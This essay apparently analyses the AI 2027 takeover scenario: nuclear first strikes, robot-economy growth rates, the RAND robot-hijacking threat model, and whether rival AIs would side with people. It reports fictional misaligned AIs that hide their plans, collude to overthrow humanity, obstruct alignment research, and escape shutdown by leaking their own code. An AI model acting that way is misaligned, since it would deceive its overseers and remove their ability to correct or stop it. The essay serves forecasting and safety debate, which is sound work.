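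The sea is so large that a single sighting of a submarine is nearly worthless. A submarine moving at speed *v* could be anywhere within a circle of area π(*vt*)² after time *t*. At five knots, about nine kilometres an hour, the circle covers some 155,000 square kilometres after one day and 1.4 million after three. An attacker would therefore have to track every submarine continuously.

If the submarines patrol an area of 10 million square kilometres and a floating sensor can hear one from five kilometres away, covering the area would take at least 127,000 sensors. If the sensors can hear only one kilometre, it would take about 3.2 million. Better analysis of faint sounds could therefore greatly reduce the number needed, and a superintelligence might be very good at it. But somebody would still have to build the sensors, keep them working in salt water and get their signals ashore, and the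 other country would be watching and would probably sink them. An economy that made a million robots a month could do this, but today's economy would need years.

The attacker also needs almost complete success. With eight submarines at sea and a 95% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. That leaves a one-in-three chance that at least one survives, and a single American submarine carries roughly 90 warheads. At 99% each, the chance of a survivor is still about 8%. These figures assume that each submarine's survival is independent of the others', but an undetected change in tactics might save all eight, or an unexpected method of detection might expose them.

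Interceptors could stop some of the survivors' missiles. The main American system has 44 interceptors, so it could not stop 90 warheads. A larger system that stopped 90% of them would let nine through. To have an even chance of stopping all 90, it would need a better than 99% chance of stopping each one. It would also have to work the first time, against decoys it had never been tested on.

China had around 600 warheads in 2025 and far fewer submarines than the United States, so an American AI would have an easier task than a Chinese one. Choussat suggests that mass-produced drones could let weaker states threaten superpowers without nuclear weapons, which would spread the power to deter instead of giving one side a monopoly.

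An attack on command systems would need the fewest new weapons. If the president could not reach the submarines, their crews might never launch their missiles. Governments have prepared for this. Every British prime minister writes letters by hand to the submarine commanders, who keep them in a safe and open them only if Britain appears to have been destroyed. A hacker who cut off communications could not alter these letters.

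Scharre worries about the opposite failure, in which AI makes a mistaken nuclear launch more likely. Governments want nuclear weapons to work whenever a leader authorises their use and never to be used otherwise, and adding AI can make one goal easier to meet at the expense of the other. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged a warning of an American missile attack to be a false alarm. A machine with the same faulty data might have passed the warning on. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement is not binding. A country that feared a disarming strike, as both do in AI 2027, would have a reason to rely on machines for a faster response.

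In the scenario, nobody defeats either country's nuclear forces, which survive until the AIs are in charge of them. Nuclear weapons deter foreign governments, but they are of little use against an AI that runs in a country's own data centres and has its generals' trust.

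## Building a robot workforce

An AI that controlled every army on Earth would still need people to run its power stations, replace its broken chips and drive spare parts to its data centres. If it killed them, its computers would soon stop. In AI 2027, robots take over this work before Consensus-1 attacks, so the date of the attack depends on how fast factories can build robots.

### The work people still do for AI

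In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree about when AI could manage without people. Cotra calls an AI self-sufficient if it could maintain itself and keep growing even after a plague had killed every human. Its machines would have to run the power plants, make repairs, mine quartz, refine it into silicon and make chips. She guesses that tens of millions of people do the work that sustains existing AI, and Lee accepts that figure. But Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

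Running the power grid would be more urgent than making chips. A data centre needs electricity every second, and many power grids would probably fail within days if nobody operated them, whereas chips last for years. An AI with plenty of spare chips could do without a chip factory for a while, as long as its robots could keep the grid running and restart the factory before the spares ran out.

According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an AI needs robots only to run the planet without people. It could rule over people without robots, or kill everyone without them if it didn't mind dying too. The essay's guess is that building the robots might take about a year, with chip factories the main difficulty. It also says other countries could see a half-built robot economy and attack it. In AI 2027, no country attacks because the US and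 Chinese governments have both asked for the factories.

Cotra and Lee both expect an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers through cameras and earpieces, much as Agent-5 does in 2028. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. An AI could then rely on a small group of coerced or willing people. Lee expects the number to stay much higher, because the jobs machines can't finish are scattered around the world. If a factory needs a mineral from Chile, someone has to be at the mine to do the last 1% of the work.

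### From car factories to algae

In AI 2027, Agent-5 converts existing factories to make robots that are better and cheaper than today's. The robots help build newer factories, and most of what those make goes into building still more factories. By the end of 2028 the special economic zones produce a million robots a month. If the zones had to supply themselves, their economy would double in about a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect it to double faster than that, because the zones can buy materials from the human economy until they have enough mining machines and solar panels of their own.

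They base the estimate on things that already grow:

| What grows | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| The human economy | About 20 years |
| The fastest-growing national economies, such as China's | Under 10 years |
| A car factory, judged by how long it takes to make its own weight in cars | Under a year |
| Plants and insects | Sometimes only weeks |
| An artificial alga that a superintelligence might eventually design | Half a day |

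A car factory is the closest comparison, but it doesn't make its own presses, paint shops and assembly lines, or the steelworks and power stations that supply it. A robot economy would have to make all of these.

A simple model shows what a one-year doubling time requires. Suppose that factories make equipment equal to their own weight every *T* months, that a share *s* of it goes into new factories, and that each new factory takes *L* months to start work. The economy then grows at a steady monthly rate *r*, where

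*r* = (*s*/*T*) × e^(−*rL*),

and it doubles every 0.69/*r* months. If *T* is 12 months, the doubling times are:

| Time to get a new factory working | All output goes into expansion | 60% goes into expansion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 14 months |
| 8 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| 24 months | 20 months | 26 months |

The robot economy could double in about a year if it built factories as fast as the quickest builders in China and put nearly all its output into expansion. In AI 2027, some of the output goes to weapons and consumer goods, which would slow it down. On the other hand, the model assumes a superintelligence never finds a way to make equipment faster.

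The arithmetic behind the algae also works. A cell weighing a billionth of a gram would need about 88 doublings to cover the oceans with a kilogram of algae per square metre, which would take 44 days at two doublings a day. But limited sunlight would slow the last stages. A square metre of sea receives roughly 17 megajoules a day, and algae that stored 5% of it would gain only about 40 grams a day. At that rate, the final doubling, from half a kilogram to a kilogram, would take about 12 days. Real algae also run out of nutrients such as iron. AI 2027 mentions the algae only as a distant possibility, and its timeline doesn't depend on them.

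### Willow Run, Ford and the desert

Alexander's main precedent, on Astral Codex Ten, is Willow Run, a bomber factory the American government asked Ford to build during the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber an hour. Alexander attributes this to near-unlimited money, government support, talented managers and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories.

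Alexander expects a superintelligence to have the same advantages. Investors would rush to fund it, and governments would fear falling behind China. The AI would supply the talent and could buy the factories. In 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all the American car companies except Tesla combined, so he thought it could buy Ford at any time.

Willow Run's early history is less encouraging. Ford broke ground in April 1941 but had finished only a few dozen bombers by the end of 1942. It had to redraw the plans for mass production, keep up with changes to the aircraft, and find workers for a site well outside Detroit. A superintelligence could have redrawn the plans in minutes and talked each new worker through the job, but it would still have had to wait for machine tools. The bomber was also a proven design, whereas Agent-5's robots would be new.

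Buying Ford would not provide everything a robot maker needs, because car companies buy many of their parts from other firms, and those firms would also have to change what they make.

Alexander thinks the special economic zones would be the natural next step and could go on any spare land, even a desert. At first, the AI would probably have to use human workers in existing car factories in cities such as Detroit, though a government could also create small zones covering a few city blocks.

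*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, reports that a new factory can start operating in six to nine months in China but usually takes more than two years in the West. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. A zone that let Western companies build new factories at Chinese speed could therefore save them more than a year. But Tesla's Shanghai plant, one of the fastest examples, still took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production.

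AI 2027 assumes that if officials in the 1940s could convert an economy to war production in three years, a superintelligence could do it in one. Alexander is sceptical, but says that Kokotajlo and the other forecasters have done their research and that he can only object "based on vague heuristics".

### What other forecasters expect

For the calculations, Alexander refers readers to Ben Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* When Todd wrote, a humanoid robot cost about $100,000, and makers produced perhaps 10,000 a year. In the solar industry, costs fell by about 20% each time production doubled. If robots followed the same pattern, a thousandfold increase in production, or about ten doublings, would cut the price to about a tenth (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). A $10,000 robot that worked day and night for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour, plus maintenance and electricity. Todd concludes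 that demand could reach a billion robots a year.

Todd estimates that car factories could make roughly a billion robots a year, and he thinks they might reach that rate in under five years. The world produces about 90 million cars a year, weighing 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. A robot weighs about 80 kilograms, and he assumes the factories would be half as efficient at making robots as cars. Without car factories, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take about 17 years even if output doubled every year. He guesses that a superintelligence could make the process two to ten times faster, which would cut the five years to between six months and two and a half years.

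In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect three stages over the longer run. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and the factories and robots together could reproduce themselves about once a year. Finally, microscopic machines might reproduce in days or weeks. The second stage closely matches AI 2027's one-year doubling time.

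These forecasts differ mainly in what they assume about AI. IDC (2026), a market research firm, extrapolates from the existing market. Denain and Rivière suppose that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027 but that human managers still run the factories. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up* guessed what would happen with a superintelligence in charge.

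| Forecast | Humanoid robots a year | When |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | 510,000 | 2030 |
| Denain and Rivière | 5–10 million, if parts makers expand aggressively | End of 2030 |
| AI 2027 (robots of any kind) | 12 million | End of 2028 |
| Todd | About 1 billion | Perhaps within five years of robots becoming good enough |
| LessWrong reader | 1 billion | About a year after superintelligence |

### Sixtyfold in a year

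The scenario's robot build-up is steep compared with recent shipments. Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, or about 5,300 a month, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台* (2026), which cites the research firm Counterpoint. Reaching a million a month would take a 188-fold increase, or about 7.6 doublings. The time available for each doubling depends on when the build-up begins.

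| Starting point | Humanoids a month | Doublings needed | Time left until the end of 2028 | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 5,300 | 7.6 | 28 months | 3.7 months |
| December 2027, with no growth before then | 5,300 | 7.6 | 12 months | 7 weeks |
| December 2027, with the growth Denain and Rivière expect | 17,000 | 5.9 | 12 months | 9 weeks |
| Mid-2028, if that growth continues until the zones open | 26,000 | 5.2 | 6 months | 5 weeks |

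Recent growth has been fast, but slower than that. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 were almost four times those of a year earlier, so they doubled about every six months.

The third row of the table requires output to grow 60-fold in a year. Denain and Rivière looked at how quickly production grew after earlier shocks. American synthetic rubber in the Second World War grew fastest, by a factor of about 4.7 a year, compared with 4.5 for tanks and 2.8 for fighter planes.

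The exact number of robots doesn't matter much. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists counts for the first half of the year that range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. If the true figure were 50% higher than Counterpoint's, the world would need only 0.6 fewer doublings.

Company announcements can also mislead by reporting total output instead of the rate of production. PrimeBOT, a Chinese maker of personal robots, reported in November that its total output had risen from 5,000 to 10,000 in two weeks, according to *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (Zhang, 2026). That is about 11,000 robots a month if the company keeps up that pace, but it doesn't mean that its rate of production doubles every two weeks.

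AI 2027 describes production of a million robots a month but does not say that they are humanoids. In 2025 the world made about 33 million wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners), 16 million drones and 570,000 robotic arms, or about 4 million robots a month. The scenario's number is remarkable only if its robots are versatile enough to replace people.

Even in China, factories could hardly build more than one new generation of factories within a year, so most of the 60-fold increase would have to come from converting existing industry all at once. By Todd's method, that looks easy, because making a million robots a month (about a billion kilograms a year) at half efficiency would take about 1.4% of the world's car-making capacity.

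Parts are a much bigger obstacle. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precise gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's whole supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, and the scenario needs 24 times as many. They think supply could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 with very strong demand, because reducers don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms that chips do. The scenario's 24-fold increase is within that range but happens two years earlier.

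A superintelligence might design robots that need fewer reducers, for example by giving them simple grippers instead of fingers. Workers would be easier to find than reducers. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and up to 120,000 to run them.

The car maker Tesla began building its Optimus humanoid robot on high-volume lines in California in 2026 but gave no production target (EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026)). The Chinese car maker Xpeng aims to make more than 1,000 humanoids a month by the end of the year, according to China Economic Review's *Xpeng aims to produce 1,000 humanoid robots per month by year end* (2026).

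### What robots can do in late 2026

Robots are now doing real work in a few factories. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This was a proof of concept, and a robot that fails once in 25 attempts would still need people nearby to correct its mistakes.

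AI models not designed specially for robots can also control them. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. At that rate, a job requiring five such tasks in a row would succeed about 8% of the time (0.61⁵), compared with 82% at the success rate of the Mercedes trial.

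The Chinese company AgiBot has used humanoid robots to check products on a factory line. Setting up the first workstation took about four months, but each copy of it took one to two weeks, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). This supports AI 2027, since a superintelligence could copy a skill to every robot as soon as one had learned it.

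AgiBot's forecasts deserve more caution. In July the company expected to ship between 40,000 and 50,000 robots in 2026. Counterpoint market shares reported by HumanoidMegaHub imply that it shipped about 14,000 humanoids in the first nine months, though its forecast may include other kinds of robot.

Few of the humanoids sold so far do useful physical work. IDC found that more than 85% of those in use in 2025 were for performances, education, guided tours and data collection. Counterpoint put manufacturing at 13% and logistics at 5% of shipments in the first half of 2026, together about 660 robots a month. Li (2026) writes in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that Chinese companies have shown they can build humanoids in large numbers, but not yet that the robots work reliably and cheaply enough to be worth buying.

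Cotra and Lee disagree about what limits the robots. Cotra suspects that they mainly lack good enough brains. If so, a superintelligence could quickly make use of the roughly 50,000 humanoids built since the start of 2025. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands, which can't sense touch or control force as ours can. He accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do a lot if engineers redesigned other machines to suit them.

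### Materials and logistics

A reader of Todd's essay expands on Kaveh's objection that even a brilliant planner has to move enormous amounts of material around the planet. In his experience, the factory itself is rarely the bottleneck. Plants shut down because a storm or illness has interrupted their supplies, or because they have run out of one kind of chip. A large car factory depends on rings of suppliers that can fill a whole region, as they do around Volkswagen's home town of Wolfsburg.

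The same reader thinks that robots are much harder to make than cars because each one has many joints that need precise assembly and then calibration. He compares them to surgical robots and the chambers in which chip makers process silicon, which are largely built by hand and cost millions of dollars. He expects the move from the laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

Evidence from 2026 partly answers him. Factories already make humanoids by the thousand, and Chinese companies sell four-legged robots for as little as $1,600, less than a tenth of what the American company Boston Dynamics charges. Denain and Rivière found that most parts, such as cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring, are plentiful enough for a huge increase in production.

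Moving the materials would not be a serious problem at first either. A million robots a month would weigh 80,000 tonnes, while the car industry already makes about 11 million tonnes of cars a month. In AI 2027, the zones also buy from human suppliers for as long as they need to, so the scenario does not assume that a superintelligence copies the world's supply chains overnight.

Kaveh's objection is stronger against the end of the story. In early 2030 Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Solar panels weigh roughly ten kilograms per square metre, so covering an area the size of Iceland would take about a billion tonnes of them. Making that many in three months would mean producing them at a rate of 4 billion tonnes a year, about twice the world's current steel output.

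At the growth rates AI 2027 gives, the robot economy would not be nearly large enough for the scenario's mid-2030 scenes. If it doubled every 8 to 12 months after the end of 2028, it would be only three to five times as large by mid-2030. The scenes would require growth closer to that of plants and insects, which AI 2027 describes only as something that might eventually happen.

### Repairs and know-how

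The size of the robot workforce also depends on how long each robot lasts. If production is steady, the number in working order levels off at monthly output multiplied by lifespan in months. At a million robots a month, that would be 12 million if each lasted a year, but only about 230,000 if each wore out after a week.

Lee names durability as one of two major things that today's humanoid robots lack, along with hands as good as ours. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Six years before the debate, he wrote an article about Starship, a company whose simple wheeled robots deliver lunch on a university campus. The robots worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon,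 perhaps because repairs take up too much of its profit.

The robots would also need to know how to do the work. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

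Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, since chip factories can't keep up with demand. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error. In AI 2027, the AIs would also have had about two years to learn from workers in the zones, whom Agent-5 instructs in every detail of building factories.

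Cotra thinks that instead of building robots, a superintelligence might direct people and laboratory machines to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. This would first require the kind of slow experiments that hold up other new technologies, and she and Lee disagree about how long those would take.

Whether Consensus-1 could manage without people in mid-2030 depends on the number and quality of its robots. If output started at a million a month at the end of 2028 and doubled every 8 to 12 months, factories would make another 30 to 45 million robots by the time of the attack. Each could work about four times as many hours a week as a person. They might be enough to replace the tens of millions of people who keep AI running today, but only if they were roughly as capable as people, rarely broke down and included some that could run a chip factory.

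### Robots that people have already built

An AI might not need to build its own robots if it could take over other people's. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), warns that a single software update could one day give an attacker control of millions of robots. Robots are controlled by computers, so a flaw shared by many of them would let a state or a rogue AI command them all at once.

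Their main example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks nearby, while other vehicles block the highways and driverless trains block the railways. The attack would endanger a million people and disrupt a third of America's container shipping capacity. Repairs might then be slow, because robots would have replaced many of the people who knew how to make them.

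The threat would be greatest if a few companies supplied most of the robots. Vermeer and colleagues worry particularly about China, where many of the leading makers of humanoid robots are based.

Hijacked robots would be much better at destroying things than at keeping an AI running. A hijacked delivery van could block a road but not repair a transformer. To keep itself running, an AI would need large numbers of robots that can move freely, use their hands well and make their own decisions without a connection to a data centre. Vermeer and colleagues see the most danger in this combination. They recommend designing robots for safety from the start, favouring specialised machines over general ones, requiring minimum levels of security, and banning the riskiest combinations of abilities. They accept that almost any such restriction could make a country less economically competitive.

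Lee expects companies to favour specialised machines, because a robot bolted to the factory floor is usually cheaper and more durable than one that walks. A company can automate 95–99% of a job this way and pay a person to do the rest. If he is right, AI would depend on people for much longer, even in a world full of robots. In AI 2027, however, Agent-5 designs the robots itself and both governments want as many as possible, so Agent-5 does not need to hack them.

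## Rival AIs and defensive technology

A robot army gives an AI decisive power only if nobody else has a comparable army or a way to survive an attack. AI 2027's third premise is that nobody does. Whether this is true depends on what everyone else would have by the time the leading AI became dangerous.

### Buterin's critique

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin sets aside the timing of superintelligence and objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike economic and destructive powers within a few years while everyone else's economy and defences stay roughly where they were. He thinks this contradicts the scenario's own graphics, which show medical cures and, by 2029, the copying of minds into computers. He concludes that the leading AI's ability to eliminate everyone else is not fixed in advance, and that people can reduce it by making the world harder to attack.

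Buterin had already set out his approach in a late 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism", which he discussed with 80,000 Hours. Supporters call the approach d/acc, where the d can stand for defence or decentralisation. Buterin contrasts two ways of protecting sheep, armouring them or hunting down all the wolves. Hunting the wolves means giving one authority the power to watch everybody and stop any threat. He prefers armour because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and turn it against the public.

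The defences Buterin proposes include clean air, tests for unknown viruses and software without exploitable flaws. He also wants manufacturers to design critical chips so that others can verify them, and mentions IRIS, a project for inspecting hardware. He would like local authorities to protect people with technology they have developed themselves or can examine, and worries that lazy governments will all depend on one supplier, such as the American software company Palantir.

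Buterin also wants everyone to have an AI that runs on their own device and is explicitly loyal to them. Taiwan's Message Checker app, which scans messages on a user's phone for suspicious links and rumours, is an early and very limited example. People facing a superintelligent persuader would then have a slightly less superintelligent analyst helping them. The experiment in which a weaker AI warned people about manipulation suggests this could help. Buterin doubts everyone could have such an analyst on AI 2027's schedule, but thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

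If Buterin is right, racing to build a single dominant AI makes people less safe, because nobody could counter it if it turned out to be misaligned. He therefore wants several developers to stay close to the leader, and he thinks hostility to freely downloadable models is a mistake. But he doesn't want to speed up the most advanced AI. He thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and he favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He calls both his own arguments and AI 2027 speculative.

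### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo agreed that a single dominant AI should not be the only plan and that opposing open models is becoming riskier. He disagreed about defensive technology, arguing that societies deal with murder mostly by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't practical. He thinks superintelligence is similar, in that the world could tolerate misalignment in some weaker AIs but not in the strongest one.

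Kokotajlo argued that people would not have loyal personal AIs in the race ending, because nobody in it learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. An academic group might discover how to align a human-level AI in 2028, but Agent-5 could already obstruct the group's work by then. Lifland thought it mattered more whether people could test an AI's loyalty by that time. Agent-5 would have to stop them from finding such a test, which he thought might be hard for an AI that was only somewhat superhuman.

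Yudkowsky doubted that defenders would act in time. He asked why, if defensive AI reliably stays ahead, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots can feed. AI has proved good at weakening belief in conspiracy theories, so the obstacle may be getting a tool to the people who need it. That would also be a problem for Buterin's programme.

Kokotajlo argued that the scenario does not contradict itself, since AIs from OpenBrain or DeepCent, or AIs derived from them, develop almost all of its new technologies. He imagines that the leading companies buy, partner with or crush their competitors. He thought even a separate company with a friendly AI would probably lose if it were six months behind. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expected the extra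 work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than three months.

Buterin distinguishes surviving a surprise attack from winning a war. Even if France's networks could withstand superintelligent hackers, its army would still face robots and drones from the world's two largest economies. He mainly wants defences good enough to deter an attack, which is easier than winning a war.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of AI 2027 and predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who would build the loyal analysts and when.

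### Whether rival AIs would side with people

A rival AI protects people only if it opposes the leading AI. Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. This happens in AI 2027. DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, but it recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. It keeps this to itself and makes a deal with Agent-5.

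In the discussion that Kokotajlo started, Davidson asked why the AIs would make deals with one another rather than with people. Only one AI would have to inform on the others to expose the plot. Humans can offer rewards openly and enforce contracts in court, while an AI that is lying to humans and breaking their laws gives other AIs a reason to doubt its promises. Davidson compared the plotters to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another after they win.

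Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, thought any deal between humans and a superintelligence would be a sham, because people could not enforce it and the superintelligence could rig any checking tools it gave them.

Finnveden wanted people to try such deals but doubted they would be enough. Humans might not be able to judge which AI was telling the truth about the others. They were also unlikely to offer a large share of all future resources, even if that would prevent a takeover. Davidson conceded that AIs might eventually be better than humans at pursuing useful deals. But he pointed out that a few people could make a credible offer without everyone's agreement, and that a small share might satisfy an AI that gained little from having more.

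The AI Futures Project scenario in which OpenBrain's American rivals are only a month behind contains both kinds of deal. One rival, Elaris Labs, has an aligned AI called Elara-3. Agent-4 fears that OpenBrain will shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and joins forces with DeepCent's misaligned AI, later renamed Deep-2. After the American government shuts it down, Agent-4 leaks its own code to the world, and more than a dozen countries start using it.

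By late 2027 the two misaligned AIs, Deep-2 and Agent-4, control many weapons but estimate only a 10% chance of taking over. They expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon because it has far more computing power. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would prefer any guaranteed share above 10% to that gamble. They offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe, and Elara-3 and the White House accept. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and the United States and its allies the rest.

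Close competition saves humanity in this story, though humanity suffers great losses, and only because one company aligned its AI. The scenario's main writer attributes this plot choice partly to his being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. He thinks an aligned AI benefits from telling the truth and having human support, while a misaligned AI can break laws, act without permission and attack wherever attacking is easier than defending. Kokotajlo found the pace a little too fast and the outcome a little too optimistic, but said similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

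### The arithmetic of a lead

In AI 2027, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week in September 2027, and DeepCent is two months behind. At that pace, the gap is worth about nine years of algorithmic progress at the old speed. That is about the time between the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the models of 2026. But better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, so nine years of algorithmic progress alone would be a smaller advance than the one from 2017 to 2026.

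The gap can reach nine years only if that much progress remains to be made. In their example of AIs that hit hard limits within weeks, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, might halve only five to ten times before progress levels off. That would make training about 30 to 1,000 times cheaper. After that, the leader has little left to discover, and a rival on the same path can catch up.

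Suppose the remaining progress would take *Y* years at the old speed, both AIs make a year of that progress every week, and the rival starts *L* weeks after the leader. The gap between them never exceeds the smaller of *L* and *Y* years, and it closes *Y* + *L* weeks after the leader starts.

| Progress left to make | Leader reaches the limit | Largest gap with a two-month lead | Rival catches up | Largest gap with a six-month lead | Rival catches up |
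|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Week 5 | 5 years | Week 14 | 5 years | Week 31 |
| 10 years | Week 10 | 9 years | Week 19 | 10 years | Week 36 |
| 50 years | Week 50 | 9 years | Week 59 | 26 years | Week 76 |

Faster research widens the gap, but it also brings the limit closer. At the multiplier of 2,000 that AI 2027 gives for superintelligence, an AI would make 50 years of progress in about nine days, and a rival two months behind would still reach the same point two months later. The leader may therefore be vastly more capable than anyone else for about two months. That lead is decisive if the leader can use the time to do something the rival can't undo.

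These figures assume the rival can work as fast as the leader, which takes similar computing power. DeepCent has half as much as OpenBrain, and its lag grows from two months to three between September and November. The limit may also be very far away, or the leader may find a new kind of AI that raises it. Agent-4 is approaching the limits of its design when it builds Agent-5 on a different one.

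Davidson thought a six-month delay would probably be acceptable, because it would take years to build enough physical infrastructure for a takeover. AI 2027's growth rate supports him. If a robot economy doubles every year, a country that starts six months earlier has 1.4 times as many robots as its rival (2^0.5). A country that starts two months earlier has only 1.12 times as many, although the same lead amounts to nine years of progress in algorithms. The leader might design much better robots, but it would have to build them before the rival's AI produced similar designs.

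This is a strong argument against a quick military takeover but a weaker one against the takeover in AI 2027, which begins with officials trusting the AI. A rival AI two months behind would arrive just as officials were getting used to relying on Agent-5. It could still help if they already regularly consulted more than one company's AI.

### How large leads are in 2026

Leads among AI models have been short in recent years. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of AI ability, which combines many tests, for about a year after its release in March 2023. No later model had led for much more than three months as of mid-2026. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so we can roughly convert a difference in points into months.

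| Developer | Best model listed by mid-2026 | Score | Approximate months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | Under 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 |

The scores are uncertain by several points, and a single release can change the order. In November the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were again roughly level. People also see little difference between the leading companies' chatbots. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and in March the top four developers were within 25 points of one another. With a 22-point gap between Anthropic and fourth-placed OpenAI, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time.

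This is fairly encouraging by Kokotajlo's standard of several companies within three months, although the index doesn't measure alignment or include unreleased models. A lead also matters much less now than it does in AI 2027. If Anthropic is progressing at twice the historical rate, as METR estimated, a three-month lead equals about six months of ordinary progress. At 50 times the ordinary rate, it would equal more than 12 years.

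Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI put their average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for the first part of 2026. But the average gap in 2026 was eight points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged it about as capable as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* argues that the gap is probably wider in real work than in tests, because large companies with closed models have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

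A company can also be much further ahead in one skill than it is overall. According to Against Moloch's newsletter *AI Radar #31*, Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of past trends at turning software flaws into working attacks. It was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws for the same money, because Project Glasswing probably brought a surge in spending.

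### A head start for defenders

Project Glasswing gave defenders early access to a powerful new model in the spring of 2026. This is close to what Buterin wants, except that one company decided who could take part.

The value of the head start depends on how soon attackers get something similar. In July Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months for earlier models. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February on short hacking tasks, but on longer attacks on simulated networks it matched one from the previous November. In October Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the gap at six to seven months. AISI warned that a smaller gap leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months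 ago*.

Defenders have about half a year before anyone can download a model with similar hacking skills. That is enough time to find many flaws, but it has not been enough for maintainers to fix most of those Anthropic has reported.

Open-weight models help both attackers and defenders. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop attacks. But Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach this year, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems that stop one attack can stop millions. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. The White House's voluntary reviews of new models for hacking risk reportedly cover only some closed models, so nobody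 has to warn hospitals before a capable open-weight model comes out.
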